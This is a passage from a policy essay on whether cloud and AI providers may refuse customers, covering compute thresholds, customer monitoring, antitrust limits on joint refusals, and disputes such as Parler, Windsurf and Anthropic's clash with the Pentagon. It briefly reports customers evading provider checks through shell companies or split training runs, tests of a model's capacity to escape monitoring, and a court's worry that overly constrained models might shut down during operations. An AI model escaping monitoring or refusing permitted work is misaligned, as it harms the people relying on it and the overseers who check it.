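| Ramzanali and Rajan | AI models | No unjust or unreasonable discrimination between similarly situated customers | Foreign adversaries, listed entities, legal compliance, and (once redrafted) malicious activity and security incidents | Left open |
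| Ramzanali and Wheeler | AI models | No unjust discrimination; no cutting off competitors | None listed | Not specified |
| Sitaraman | Each AI layer considered separately | Depends on the layer | Depend on the tool | Depends on the tool |

### A public cloud as the alternative

A government could also build its own cloud, either instead of regulating private providers or alongside regulation, as the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2024) recommends. Narechania, in *Understanding market concentration in the AI supply chain*, argues that a public cloud would compete with private providers and set a baseline for fair prices. The Open Markets Institute proposes a more limited role, in which the state would host sensitive public data and serve researchers, non-profits and start-ups that the market neglects, but would not replace private companies as the main supplier.

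The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* lists two ways to obtain the equipment. Joel Dodge proposed in 2024 that the US government acquire the hardware under the Defense Production Act, which lets it direct industrial supplies towards national needs. A March 2026 paper suggests that if the AI boom ends in a crash, Congress could turn stranded data centres into a public cloud. The second plan might be cheaper, but it would help only after a crash, when customers who had been refused service would probably find it easier to rent GPUs elsewhere.

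Not all government programmes for public AI reduce dependence on private companies. Sitaraman's *Public Options* compares programmes in the UK, India, China and six other places, and sorts them into four models: outsourced provision, networked collaboration, state-corporate fusion and public options. If a government outsources the work to a hyperscaler, a customer which that hyperscaler has refused to serve may still have to deal with the same company.

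In the United States, a public cloud could protect the web forum better than most of the proposed rules for private companies, because the First Amendment would apply to the government as its owner. The government could reserve the service for scientific research, but if it offered general hosting, it could not turn the forum away for its political views. The main drawback is that the government would decide directly who gets computing power. It could underfund the service or write admission rules that favour projects it likes.

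### Has any legislature adopted these ideas?

No legislature had enacted any of these proposals by early December 2026. Sitaraman made the case about concentration in AI to US senators in November 2023, but Congress has come closest to acting with earlier bills on digital platforms. After a 2020 House investigation into digital markets, including the cloud, lawmakers considered several bipartisan bills. Congress passed neither the Ending Platform Monopolies Act, which Ramzanali says would probably have applied to the hyperscalers' parent companies, nor another bill that would have banned large platforms from favouring their own products.

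Ramzanali and Wheeler note that state legislatures could adopt neutrality rules for AI models too. They also report that the European Commission decided not to extend the Digital Markets Act to generative AI services.

Congress does not divide along party lines on AI. The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) describes an alliance of progressive Democrats and populist Republicans who want to curb large technology companies, and a rival bipartisan coalition that wants to strengthen American AI and speed up its adoption. The first group is more likely to vote for a neutrality or separation bill. But it also wants to slow AI development, so some of its members may not want a law that gives every AI developer easier access to GPUs.

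Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that the government keeps stretching laws written for other industries to cover new technology. They want Congress to create a new expert agency. That agency could define "similarly situated" in advance and update the definition as the technology changed. Under Ramzanali's sample bill, courts would have to work out the definition one lawsuit at a time.

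## What is the safety case for letting providers refuse?

The argument that cloud providers should be free to refuse dangerous customers has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Dangerous AI work needs a great deal of computing power.
2. Only a few companies can supply that much.
3. These companies can identify the customers who use it.
4. They can act faster than legislators.
5. Their power to refuse customers therefore reduces the risk from AI.

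The first three premises are weaker now than in March 2024, when researchers published a detailed plan for involving cloud companies in AI regulation.

### Four roles for cloud companies

In that plan, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, compare cloud companies to banks and airlines, which already check customers on the government's behalf. They propose four roles:

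- As securers, cloud companies protect AI models and the data behind them from theft and attack.
- As record keepers, they store information about who used how much computing power, which helps investigators trace a harmful model to its developer.
- As verifiers, they check who their customers are and whether the customers' activities match what they have declared.
- As enforcers, they limit or cut off computing power for customers who break the rules.

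A cloud company refuses customers only in its role as an enforcer, but it usually relies on what it learns as a record keeper and verifier. Instead of closing an account, it can slow the customer's work, reduce the number of chips available, or stop one program during an investigation.

Heim and colleagues mainly want refusals to rest on legal obligations rather than providers' discretion. Under their scheme, the law might forbid a provider to rent a very large cluster to a developer until the developer proved it had notified the government. Public authorities would write the rules on who may use computing power at that scale, and developers could appeal. Heim and colleagues also suggest that providers could add AI safety conditions to their terms of service and enforce them without waiting for a law. But they want the government to oversee providers too, perhaps by licensing them.

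A defender of refusal rights also has to show that a company should be free to reject a customer whom no public rule excludes.

### How much computing power does dangerous work need?

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told AI developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Heim and colleagues estimated that a training run of that size would take around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 days. They also thought a developer would struggle to avoid the threshold by splitting a run among providers. Each new generation of models usually needed about ten times as much computing power as the last, so the developer would have to find more than ten providers with huge clusters.

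On December 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, attributes this to rapid improvements in algorithms. A developer that can build a leading model below the threshold doesn't need to split the training run to stay under it.

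IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, covers Anthropic's statement that most of its Claude models that year were trained with less than 10^26 FLOPs. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish concluded that a 10^26 threshold could miss capable models, and that regulators should also consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for regulating large developers, which McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

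Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10^25 operations would take about 6,000 H100s for 90 days. That is still far beyond an ordinary customer's reach. But if better algorithms halved the computing power needed each year, three years later the same result would take only 750 chips. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called Anthropic's disclosure bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring computing power. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's statement covered only "most" of its models, so the largest ones may have used more.

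The disclosure therefore undermines the 10^26 threshold more than it undermines the first premise. McCandlish still describes computing power as an important foundation of AI research, and nobody has shown that a developer can build a leading general model on a few chips.

The premise is much weaker for specialised models. Executive Order 14110 set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. By the same estimate, a run of that size would need about 60 H100s for 90 days. The biology start-up could rent that many from a small provider, or buy them.

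A customer may also start from a model that someone else has trained, such as a downloaded open-weight model, and skip the first, most general stage of training. Radar Digital describes how later training can improve a model substantially. Three versions of Claude Sonnet performed almost identically after the first stage, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities after training was complete.

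### How many companies can supply it?

As the computing power needed for a dangerous project falls, more companies can supply it. Building a 60,000-chip cluster is a major construction project, but many neoclouds can offer a few hundred chips. Some developers also own their data centres, so no outside provider can refuse them.

The second premise is also a problem for safety advocates, because supporters of a duty to serve rely on the same fact. If a rejected customer can easily go elsewhere, the refusal does little to reduce the risk. If the customer cannot, one company's decision may end a lawful project, which greatly strengthens the case for public control over that decision.

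### What can a provider learn about its customers?

A provider already has its largest customers' payment details and knows which chips they rented, for how long and how they connected them. It can often measure how much power the machines use and how much data passes between them. Heim and colleagues interviewed six cloud companies and found that the companies often collected such technical data to improve their services.

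A provider can use these records to estimate the maximum number of operations a customer performed. It multiplies the number of chips by each chip's top speed and by the time the customer had them, then adjusts for how heavily the customer used them. But the total does not identify the work, because a customer training ten small models could rent the same chips for the same period as one training a single large model.

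Patterns in the technical data help separate these cases. During a large training run, thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate and exchange data in regular patterns, with little traffic to the internet. In one study that Heim and colleagues cite, software identified with 95% accuracy which of ten AI model designs was running. They caution that the researchers created most of the test programs themselves, and that real customers' work would vary more.

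Software that identifies the training runs covered by the rules with 95% accuracy could still cause many mistaken refusals. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 large jobs a year, and ten of them are covered training runs. The software would catch nine or ten of these but would also flag about 50 of the other 990 jobs. More than four in five flagged jobs would fall outside the rules. A flag could therefore justify asking a customer for an explanation, but not cutting off its service.

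Without seeing a customer's code or data, a provider ordinarily cannot tell whether a training run uses the genomes of dangerous viruses, whether the developer has tested the model for dangerous abilities, or what the developer will do with the model. These facts matter more for safety than those the provider can learn without such access. For the biology start-up, a provider would have to rely on the company's own account of its purpose and safeguards.

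Special hardware may eventually let a customer prove a specific fact about its work without revealing anything else. For example, a developer could prove that it had run a required safety test. Heim and colleagues describe these techniques as promising but not yet fully proven in commercial use. The same hardware can also hide a customer's code and data more thoroughly from the provider, so it helps with oversight only if the customer agrees to provide such proof.

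Recent proposals for measuring risk depend even more on information inside AI companies. OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested that each company limit its models partly by how well they predict text after the first stage of training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responds that this measure has serious drawbacks as a limit. According to Radar Digital, Anthropic would instead combine tests of a finished model's abilities, its capacity to escape monitoring, and AI's share of the work in developing new systems. Independent evaluators would see the companies' internal processes. A cloud provider that only rents out chips would see almost none of this information.

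Customers can also mislead a provider about who they are. They can use shell companies, forged documents, or accounts with several providers. Heim and colleagues recommend investigating customers the way banks investigate high-risk clients, including finding out who ultimately owns them. That is practical for a few dozen companies renting enormous clusters, but much less so for every customer with 60 chips.

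### Are companies faster than governments?

A provider can suspend an account within minutes, while governments are often slower. The Commerce Department, for example, proposed know-your-customer rules in January 2024 and still had not finalized them when Ramzanali drafted his bill in 2025.

Export controls are an even longer-running example. In January 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that controls sensitive exports, decided that its rules did not cover renting out computing power remotely. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS repeated this position in 2014. So a foreign company that could not buy restricted American chips could still legally rent them in another country. BIS did not close most of this gap until November 2026.

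Once BIS decided to act, however, it moved quickly. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the bureau filed its new rule for public inspection on November 16 and put it into force three days later. The public can still comment until January 19, 2027.

A regulator that already has legal authority is a better comparison for companies than the legislators in the fourth premise. Such a regulator could order a provider to stop serving a customer almost as fast as the provider could decide to. A provider's freedom to refuse customers is most useful when a new danger appears and no regulator has the authority to act.

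### Which refusals does the law require?

The January 2024 proposal would have required American IaaS providers, and foreign companies that resell their services, to verify the identities of all foreign customers and their ultimate owners. Providers would have had to tell the Commerce Department when a foreign customer trained a very large AI model. The department could also have ordered them to restrict service to foreign customers, or whole countries, with a record of using American servers for cyberattacks.

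A rule for foreign customers would in practice require providers to check Americans too, because a provider cannot tell whether an anonymous applicant is foreign without asking for proof. Heim and colleagues report criticism that such broad checks would intrude on privacy, make American providers less competitive, and do little to stop cyberattacks. The researchers would instead focus checks on customers, American or foreign, who use enough computing power to build the most advanced models.

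The proposal's requirement to report AI training came from Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The identity checks came from an earlier order, issued in January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from hiding behind rented American servers.

The chip rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 goes further than identity checks because it can require a refusal. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on chip exports. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide significant computing power to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo.

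Computing power is "significant" above 12 million units of total processing performance. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 of them. By Heim and colleagues' estimate, 760 H100s would need nearly 20 years to perform 10^26 operations, so the rule covers customers much too small to train a model of that size quickly. The rule adds together the capacity of linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing the work among them.

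The rule also applies when an operator changes how it uses chips it already has. A data centre in Malaysia that bought GPUs for local hospitals would need a licence before renting a significant number of them to a Chinese AI developer. Operators that were already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

These requirements depend on where a customer's parent company is based, not on how dangerous its work is. They apply in much the same way to a Chinese retailer predicting demand for shoes and a Chinese developer training a powerful model, but they do not apply to a reckless American developer. They are mainly a national security measure, but they show that a government can define a class of customers, set a numerical limit, and make providers enforce it.

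The following table separates refusals by who makes the decision:

| Customer | Must the provider refuse? | Who decides? | What does the provider need to know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company under sanctions | Yes, unless the government permits the service | Government | The customer's identity and owners |
| A Chinese developer that wants more than the limit from a data centre covered by the chip rule | Yes, unless BIS grants a licence | Government | Where the ultimate parent is based, and how much computing power it would use |
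| A customer who will not prove its identity | Not generally; the 2024 proposal would have required checks on foreign customers | Provider | Whether the customer's reasons are believable |
| A customer who breaks the provider's acceptable-use policy but not the law | No | Provider | What the customer did |
| The biology start-up | No | Provider | The purpose of the model, its safeguards, and how others might misuse it |

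Legal requirements can also lead providers to refuse customers they are allowed to serve. US export law treats awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge of it. A provider that cannot find out who owns a customer may therefore turn it away to avoid a penalty, even if the customer is lawful. A clear way to ask BIS for a ruling would reduce such mistakes.

Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that no law explicitly required providers to stop a foreign customer from training an advanced model merely because someone might later misuse it. The chip rule now blocks some of these customers because of where they are based, but not others. An American customer can still train such a model unless its provider refuses.

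### Would providers use the power well?

Even if all four premises were true, the conclusion would not follow, because providers must also have a good reason to refuse dangerous customers and must usually identify them correctly. Leaving aside how providers have actually used their power, their incentives alone give grounds for doubt.

Refusing a customer can be expensive. A customer that rents 6,000 GPUs for 90 days at $3 per GPU per hour pays about $39 million. If the provider has no other customer for those GPUs, it loses nearly all of that income by refusing, while most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people. When GPUs are scarce, the provider can rent them to someone else and loses much less, so its willingness to refuse may depend on demand for GPUs as well as on the danger.

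The conflict of interest is worse when a provider has invested in the customer. If Anthropic succeeds, Amazon gains as both an investor and a supplier, and Microsoft is in the same position with OpenAI. Heim and colleagues warn that such partners have unusually strong reasons to cooperate in false reporting, because both profit from rapid progress in AI. The conflict is more direct still for a company that trains models in its own data centres, because it would have to refuse computing power to itself.

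The customers with these ties include some of the developers most able to build dangerous models. A defender of refusal rights can reply that such customers are few, and that a provider could still stop an unknown newcomer. But a provider might be strict with strangers and lenient with its partners, which would be unfair to the strangers and miss much of the risk. Heim and colleagues recommend outside inspections, protection for whistleblowers, and rules that keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers. All of these depend on public authority.

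Providers will also make mistakes, and a refused customer often has no way to correct them. Safety advocates can answer that serving a dangerous customer may do far more harm than refusing a safe one, since nobody can recall an engineered virus once it is released. That is a good reason to act without complete proof when the possible harm is extreme, but it does not justify denying the customer an explanation, an outside review, or a chance to show that its project is safe. The milder forms of enforcement that Heim and colleagues describe would often reduce the danger while a review took place.

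A provider could use safety as a pretext for shutting out a rival AI developer. The pretext is especially convenient because the provider can say that explaining the danger in detail would help people cause harm. Outsiders can test the claim by checking whether the provider accepts the same limits on its own models. A hyperscaler that refused a rival's training run as too dangerous while preparing a similar one would be hard to believe. Outsiders would need access to both companies' plans to make that comparison, which a regulator could demand but a refused developer ordinarily could not.

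Despite these objections, there is a reasonable case for letting providers act in an emergency, particularly when they have specific evidence about a customer. But the objections make it hard to defend a general right to reject customers on safety grounds without giving reasons to anyone.

### Why joint refusals are legally risky

A customer that one provider rejects can try another, so refusals would be more effective if providers acted together. Joint refusals would also carry much more legal risk. US antitrust law usually lets a company choose its own customers, but Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. These can include group boycotts, in which competitors agree not to deal with someone.

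In *Klor's v. Broadway-Hale Stores* (1959), a small appliance shop in San Francisco accused a department store chain and several manufacturers of agreeing not to supply it on normal terms. The Supreme Court let the claim proceed even though the loss of one small shop would barely affect the market. A refused developer that could prove an agreement among hyperscalers would avoid some of the obstacles to a claim against a single provider.

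Later decisions made the law less strict. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Court said judges should not automatically condemn every joint exclusion. Courts are most likely to condemn one automatically when the companies have market power or control something a competitor needs, and they can consider the combined power of companies that act together. Jointly refusing to serve the rival developer would therefore be the riskiest. If providers jointly refused the biology start-up, courts would probably examine the refusal more fully before deciding whether it was lawful, because the providers would not be trying to exclude a competitor.

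A safety motive would not necessarily make it lawful for cloud companies to agree to refuse a project. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to bid against one another on price, and argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because it amounted to saying that competition itself was harmful. Cloud companies could make a better argument, that they were excluding one dangerous project and still competing for everyone else's business. They would still need evidence that the project was dangerous and a reason each company could not decide alone.

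Public support for restraint can quickly lead to an antitrust claim. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that four subscribers to the companies' AI services sued in a federal court in California on September 18, 2026, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. Six days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on slowing development. Leaders of the other three companies said publicly that they agreed with him the same day. The subscribers allege that this was an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable.

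The complaint also cites a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several AI companies acknowledged competitive pressure not to slow down alone (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The subscribers accept that each company may decide for itself to slow down for safety. They object to the companies deciding together, but not to requests for legislation or an antitrust exemption.

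This case concerns how fast the companies develop their own products, not whom they serve, so it is not a boycott case. The subscribers must also prove that the public statements amounted to an agreement. But cloud companies that announced a shared policy against a kind of AI training would invite a similar allegation, and a refused customer could point to a more direct loss than a subscriber who fears slower progress.

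Cloud companies can reduce the antitrust risk by making decisions separately. Several providers may lawfully reject the same customer if each reaches its own conclusion from the same public facts. But to detect a training run split among several providers, they would have to compare records of their customers' use. Heim and colleagues warn that this could raise antitrust concerns, and suggest a technical system that would reveal only what was needed to recognise the split run. With such a system, each provider should still decide for itself what to do about the customer.

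A government order would protect companies much more, because they are not making a private agreement when they refuse a customer as federal law requires. Congress could also pass an exemption. In his essay, Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that companies don't need to wait for a waiver to begin work. A waiver limited to conversations might let cloud companies warn each other about a customer, but it would not clearly let them agree to turn that customer away.

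## How have providers used the power to refuse?

Four well-known disputes offer some evidence of what providers do. In the first two, Amazon and Microsoft cut off customers who rented cloud compute. The other two concern access to Anthropic's Claude models, not raw computing power.

### Amazon Web Services and Parler

Parler was a social network that described itself as a conservative competitor to Twitter. It had rented servers from AWS since June 2018, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021), and claimed 15 million accounts by January 2021. Parler said in its guidelines that it preferred to remove as few users and posts as possible.

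AWS's acceptable-use policy prohibited "illegal, harmful, or offensive" use. After the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, Twitter and Facebook banned President Trump, and new users rushed to Parler. By its own account, Parler developed a backlog of 26,000 posts that potentially encouraged violence. On January 9, AWS told Parler by email that it had no effective process for complying with AWS's terms and posed "a very real risk to public safety".

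The email gave Parler until 11:59 p.m. the next day. AWS said it had repeatedly raised its concerns in the preceding weeks. Parler's chief executive, John Matze, said AWS had seemed willing to cooperate and even expand the relationship, and that it had not declared a serious breach of contract until hours before the cutoff.

Parler went offline that night and sued the next morning. Apple and Google removed its app from their stores at almost the same time as AWS acted, and Matze said that other suppliers had dropped the company too. Several companies therefore responded to one public outcry in the same way, which is the situation that most worries supporters of a duty to host lawful forums. *Parler loses early legal battle* (Rosenblatt, 2021) reported that on January 21 Parler still had only a bare-bones web page, which relied on a Russian-owned service. The full network did return on February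 15, after about five weeks, with a smaller host.

Judge Barbara Rothstein refused to order AWS to restore service while the case continued. Parler did not rely on the First Amendment but brought three other claims, and Rothstein thought it was unlikely to win any of them:

- Parler alleged that AWS had conspired with Twitter to restrain trade, since AWS had left Twitter alone although its users behaved in the same way. Rothstein found no evidence of an agreement. AWS did not yet host Twitter's main feed, so it could not have suspended it.
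- Parler alleged breach of contract because AWS had not given it 30 days to fix the problem. The contract contained a 30-day clause, but the next clause let AWS suspend or end service immediately if Parler broke the terms, and Parler did not deny that it had.
- Parler alleged that AWS had wrongfully interfered with its business. Rothstein saw almost nothing to suggest an improper purpose.

Parler also said it faced "extinction" without an injunction, but it conceded that money could compensate for much of the harm. Rothstein concluded that the public interest did not favour making AWS host violent posts before Parler had a better moderation system. Parler dropped the federal suit in March 2021 and filed a new one in state court, so Rothstein never made a final ruling on its claims.

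A duty to serve would have changed the legal argument more than the immediate result. AWS could not have relied on its contract alone, because a court would have asked whether the terms were reasonable. AWS's policy banned "otherwise objectionable" content, which is probably too vague a standard to justify refusing a customer under carrier rules. But those rules allowed a firm to refuse service to prevent harm, especially after a warning, and Parler had admitted to the moderation backlog. Parler's best argument would have been about procedure. A regulator might have required AWS to give Parler a few more days' notice to move, or to take it back once its moderation worked.

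The nondiscrimination rule in Ramzanali's sample bill might have helped Parler even less. Rothstein found that Parler and Twitter were not "similarly situated", because only Parler was an AWS customer for this purpose. To win under such a rule, Parler would have had to find another social network that had a comparable problem with violent posts and that AWS had kept serving.

### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

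On August 6, 2025, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. The newspaper had investigated with +972 Magazine and Local Call, according to Capacity's *Microsoft cuts cloud and AI services to Israeli military unit* (2025). On August 15, Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review with help from an outside law firm and stated that its standard terms prohibited this kind of use.

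On September 25, 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit within Israel's Ministry of Defense (Smith, 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). His stated reason was that Microsoft does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians in any country. Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

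Smith wrote that Microsoft's review had found evidence supporting "elements" of The Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. To protect the customer's privacy, Microsoft had examined its own financial records, documents and messages but not the ministry's data. Some news reports suggested that Smith had claimed more. An account in SecurityWeek, for example, stated that the review had determined that Microsoft's products were helping to carry out mass surveillance.

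Smith also thanked The Guardian, because some of its sources had information that Microsoft could not access. Microsoft knew how much storage the ministry was using, but journalists had to alert it to what the ministry was storing. A provider would often need a similar tip to learn whether a biology start-up was working on dangerous viruses.

Smith did not say how much notice Microsoft had given the ministry. Microsoft publicly announced the review 41 days before it announced the cutoff, so the unit had time to prepare. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article and planned to transfer it to Amazon Web Services. If it did so, the refusal changed who hosted the data but did not end the surveillance. EFF, a digital rights group, wrote to Amazon and Google about how they were keeping their own human rights promises, but neither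 gave a substantive answer.

The cutoff did not lead to a court ruling. If the provider had had a duty to serve, the two sides would first have disputed whether the use was lawful. The customer was a government acting under its own law, the data was in the Netherlands, and the people under surveillance were in Gaza and the West Bank. An American regulator would be poorly placed to settle that question, and a legislature might exclude foreign militaries from the duty.

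If the duty did apply, Microsoft could argue that it had enforced a published rule covering all customers and stopped only the services connected with the suspected breach, which resembles a conduct ban more than an entity ban. However, no public authority had told Microsoft to act, and a regulator might not accept a private rule against surveillance that a government had authorised. Microsoft would also have to show that it was responding to evidence rather than to pressure from its staff. Some employees had protested against the military's use of Azure, and Microsoft had dismissed five people in connection with the protests, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft moves to block Israeli military from using some Azure cloud*.

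### Anthropic and Windsurf

Windsurf's coding tool let programmers choose among AI models from several developers, and Anthropic's Claude was one of the most popular. On June 3, 2025, Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, announced that Anthropic was ending nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to two generations of Claude. Blumberg (2025) reported in *Anthropic Abruptly Terminates Windsurf's Access to Claude Models* that Anthropic had given less than five days' notice. News outlets had already reported that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion.

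Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude 3.x models. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic said it "would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" and also cited a shortage of computing power, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude 3.x access on Windsurf* (2025). Neither reason involved misconduct by Windsurf or danger to anyone.

When Anthropic launched Claude 4 in May, it gave direct access to Cursor, Devin and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot but not to Windsurf, Techzine reported. Anthropic had its own coding tool, Claude Code, so it might have wanted to weaken a competitor. But it supplied other rival coding tools, so the prospect of OpenAI owning Windsurf explains the refusal better. That explanation is imperfect, since Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI.

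Mohan said Windsurf had wanted to pay Anthropic for the full capacity. According to The American Bazaar, Windsurf turned instead to other companies that ran Claude on their own machines, but they could not supply enough at first. Users on free plans and trials lost access to Claude unless they supplied their own key, a code that let them pay Anthropic directly. Neowin's *Anthropic cuts off Windsurf's Claude 3.x access* reports that Windsurf also offered these users its own models and a discount on one of OpenAI's.

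Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude, though Windsurf was a paying customer, because OpenAI was expected to buy the company. That deal collapsed in July 2025. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, and some of his colleagues, and Cognition bought the rest of the company. Windsurf then regained full access to Claude.

No court ruled on the dispute. An antitrust suit would probably have failed, not least because several companies sold models that could write code.

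A duty to serve that covered AI models would probably have changed the result. Windsurf was a lawful customer ready to pay, and common carriers could not turn a customer away to hurt a competitor. After the dispute, Ramzanali and Wheeler proposed a neutrality rule aimed at this kind of cutoff. Anthropic could still have cited a shortage, but it would have had to explain why it cut off Windsurf and not similar companies.

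Anthropic would have had a better argument that OpenAI could use the access to imitate its models. A developer can test its own model against a competitor's, or train its own on the competitor's answers, and OpenAI would have gained a convenient way to do both. A regulator could have addressed this by letting Anthropic ban those uses by contract and monitor for breaches. Anthropic could have replied that such breaches are hard to detect, but it acted before OpenAI had completed the acquisition.

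### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was a customer with access to Claude and wanted Anthropic to stop limiting how it used the model. The facts come mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon demanded a contract term letting it and its contractors use Claude for "all lawful purposes" (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but it would not allow Claude to be used for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

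Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that existing law did not anticipate how much surveillance AI would make possible. Anthropic added that giving up these limits would contradict its founding values.

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always contained both restrictions, so it did not need to give notice. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept terms without them. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The second threat amounted to imposing a duty to serve on one company for the benefit of one customer. Amodei refused on February 26. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move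 to another supplier.

The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The Pentagon then formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. The Pentagon had alternatives, since OpenAI announced a deal with it within hours of the break. But the military kept using Claude, which was deeply embedded in its systems, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

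Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. On August 27, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down the one based on a 2010 procurement law, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system. Lin found that Hegseth had exceeded his powers under that law, that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and that it had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond. She also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier if it disliked Anthropic's terms.

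On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1. The designation rested on a 2018 law that covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its use. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's view that the law's definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He also rejected the retaliation claim because he thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions on AI policy.

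The judges also disagreed about the technical risk. Lin relied on undisputed evidence that once the military has a model, Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it off or see what the military asks it. The D.C. Circuit answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon will need new versions. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern that "overly constrained" models might shut down unexpectedly during a military operation.

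The D.C. Circuit said it did not disagree with Lin's reading of the narrower statute, so each ruling applies only to its own designation. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant the request. Until the court acts, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them.

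A duty only to accept customers would not have settled this dispute, because Anthropic was willing to serve the Pentagon. A duty to allow every lawful use would have settled it in the Pentagon's favour, unless the law let suppliers set reasonable conditions. With that exception, Anthropic's argument about autonomous weapons would have been fairly strong, since a supplier has good reason not to offer a product for work the product cannot do safely. Its argument about surveillance would have been weaker, because it rests more on disapproval of a lawful use.

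The case also shows a problem with limiting a duty to serve to "lawful" uses. Unlike most customers, the federal government writes many of the rules for its own weapons and surveillance, so it could widen a supplier's duty by changing those rules. A legislature that wanted to avoid this could exclude government customers from the duty or let a court review the supplier's conditions.

Neither court held that Anthropic had to serve the Pentagon on the Pentagon's terms. But the D.C. Circuit's ruling makes refusing much more expensive than losing a contract. Anthropic told Lin's court that the government's measures together could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Judge Karen Henderson warned in her dissent that Anthropic's replacement would also have to choose between accepting the government's demands and risking designation as a security threat. At a hearing in May, Anthropic's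 lawyer had argued that the government could decline to buy a model that did not meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

The government's best argument concerns its dependence on suppliers. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier creates uncertainty for the military when it reserves control over lawful uses of an essential system. Ordinary cloud customers have the same worry about providers that can change their terms. This uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else or insist on a long notice period in its contracts. It does not explain why contractors that did not use Claude for military work should have had to stop dealing with Anthropic, as Hegseth first ordered.

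### Harm, competition and values

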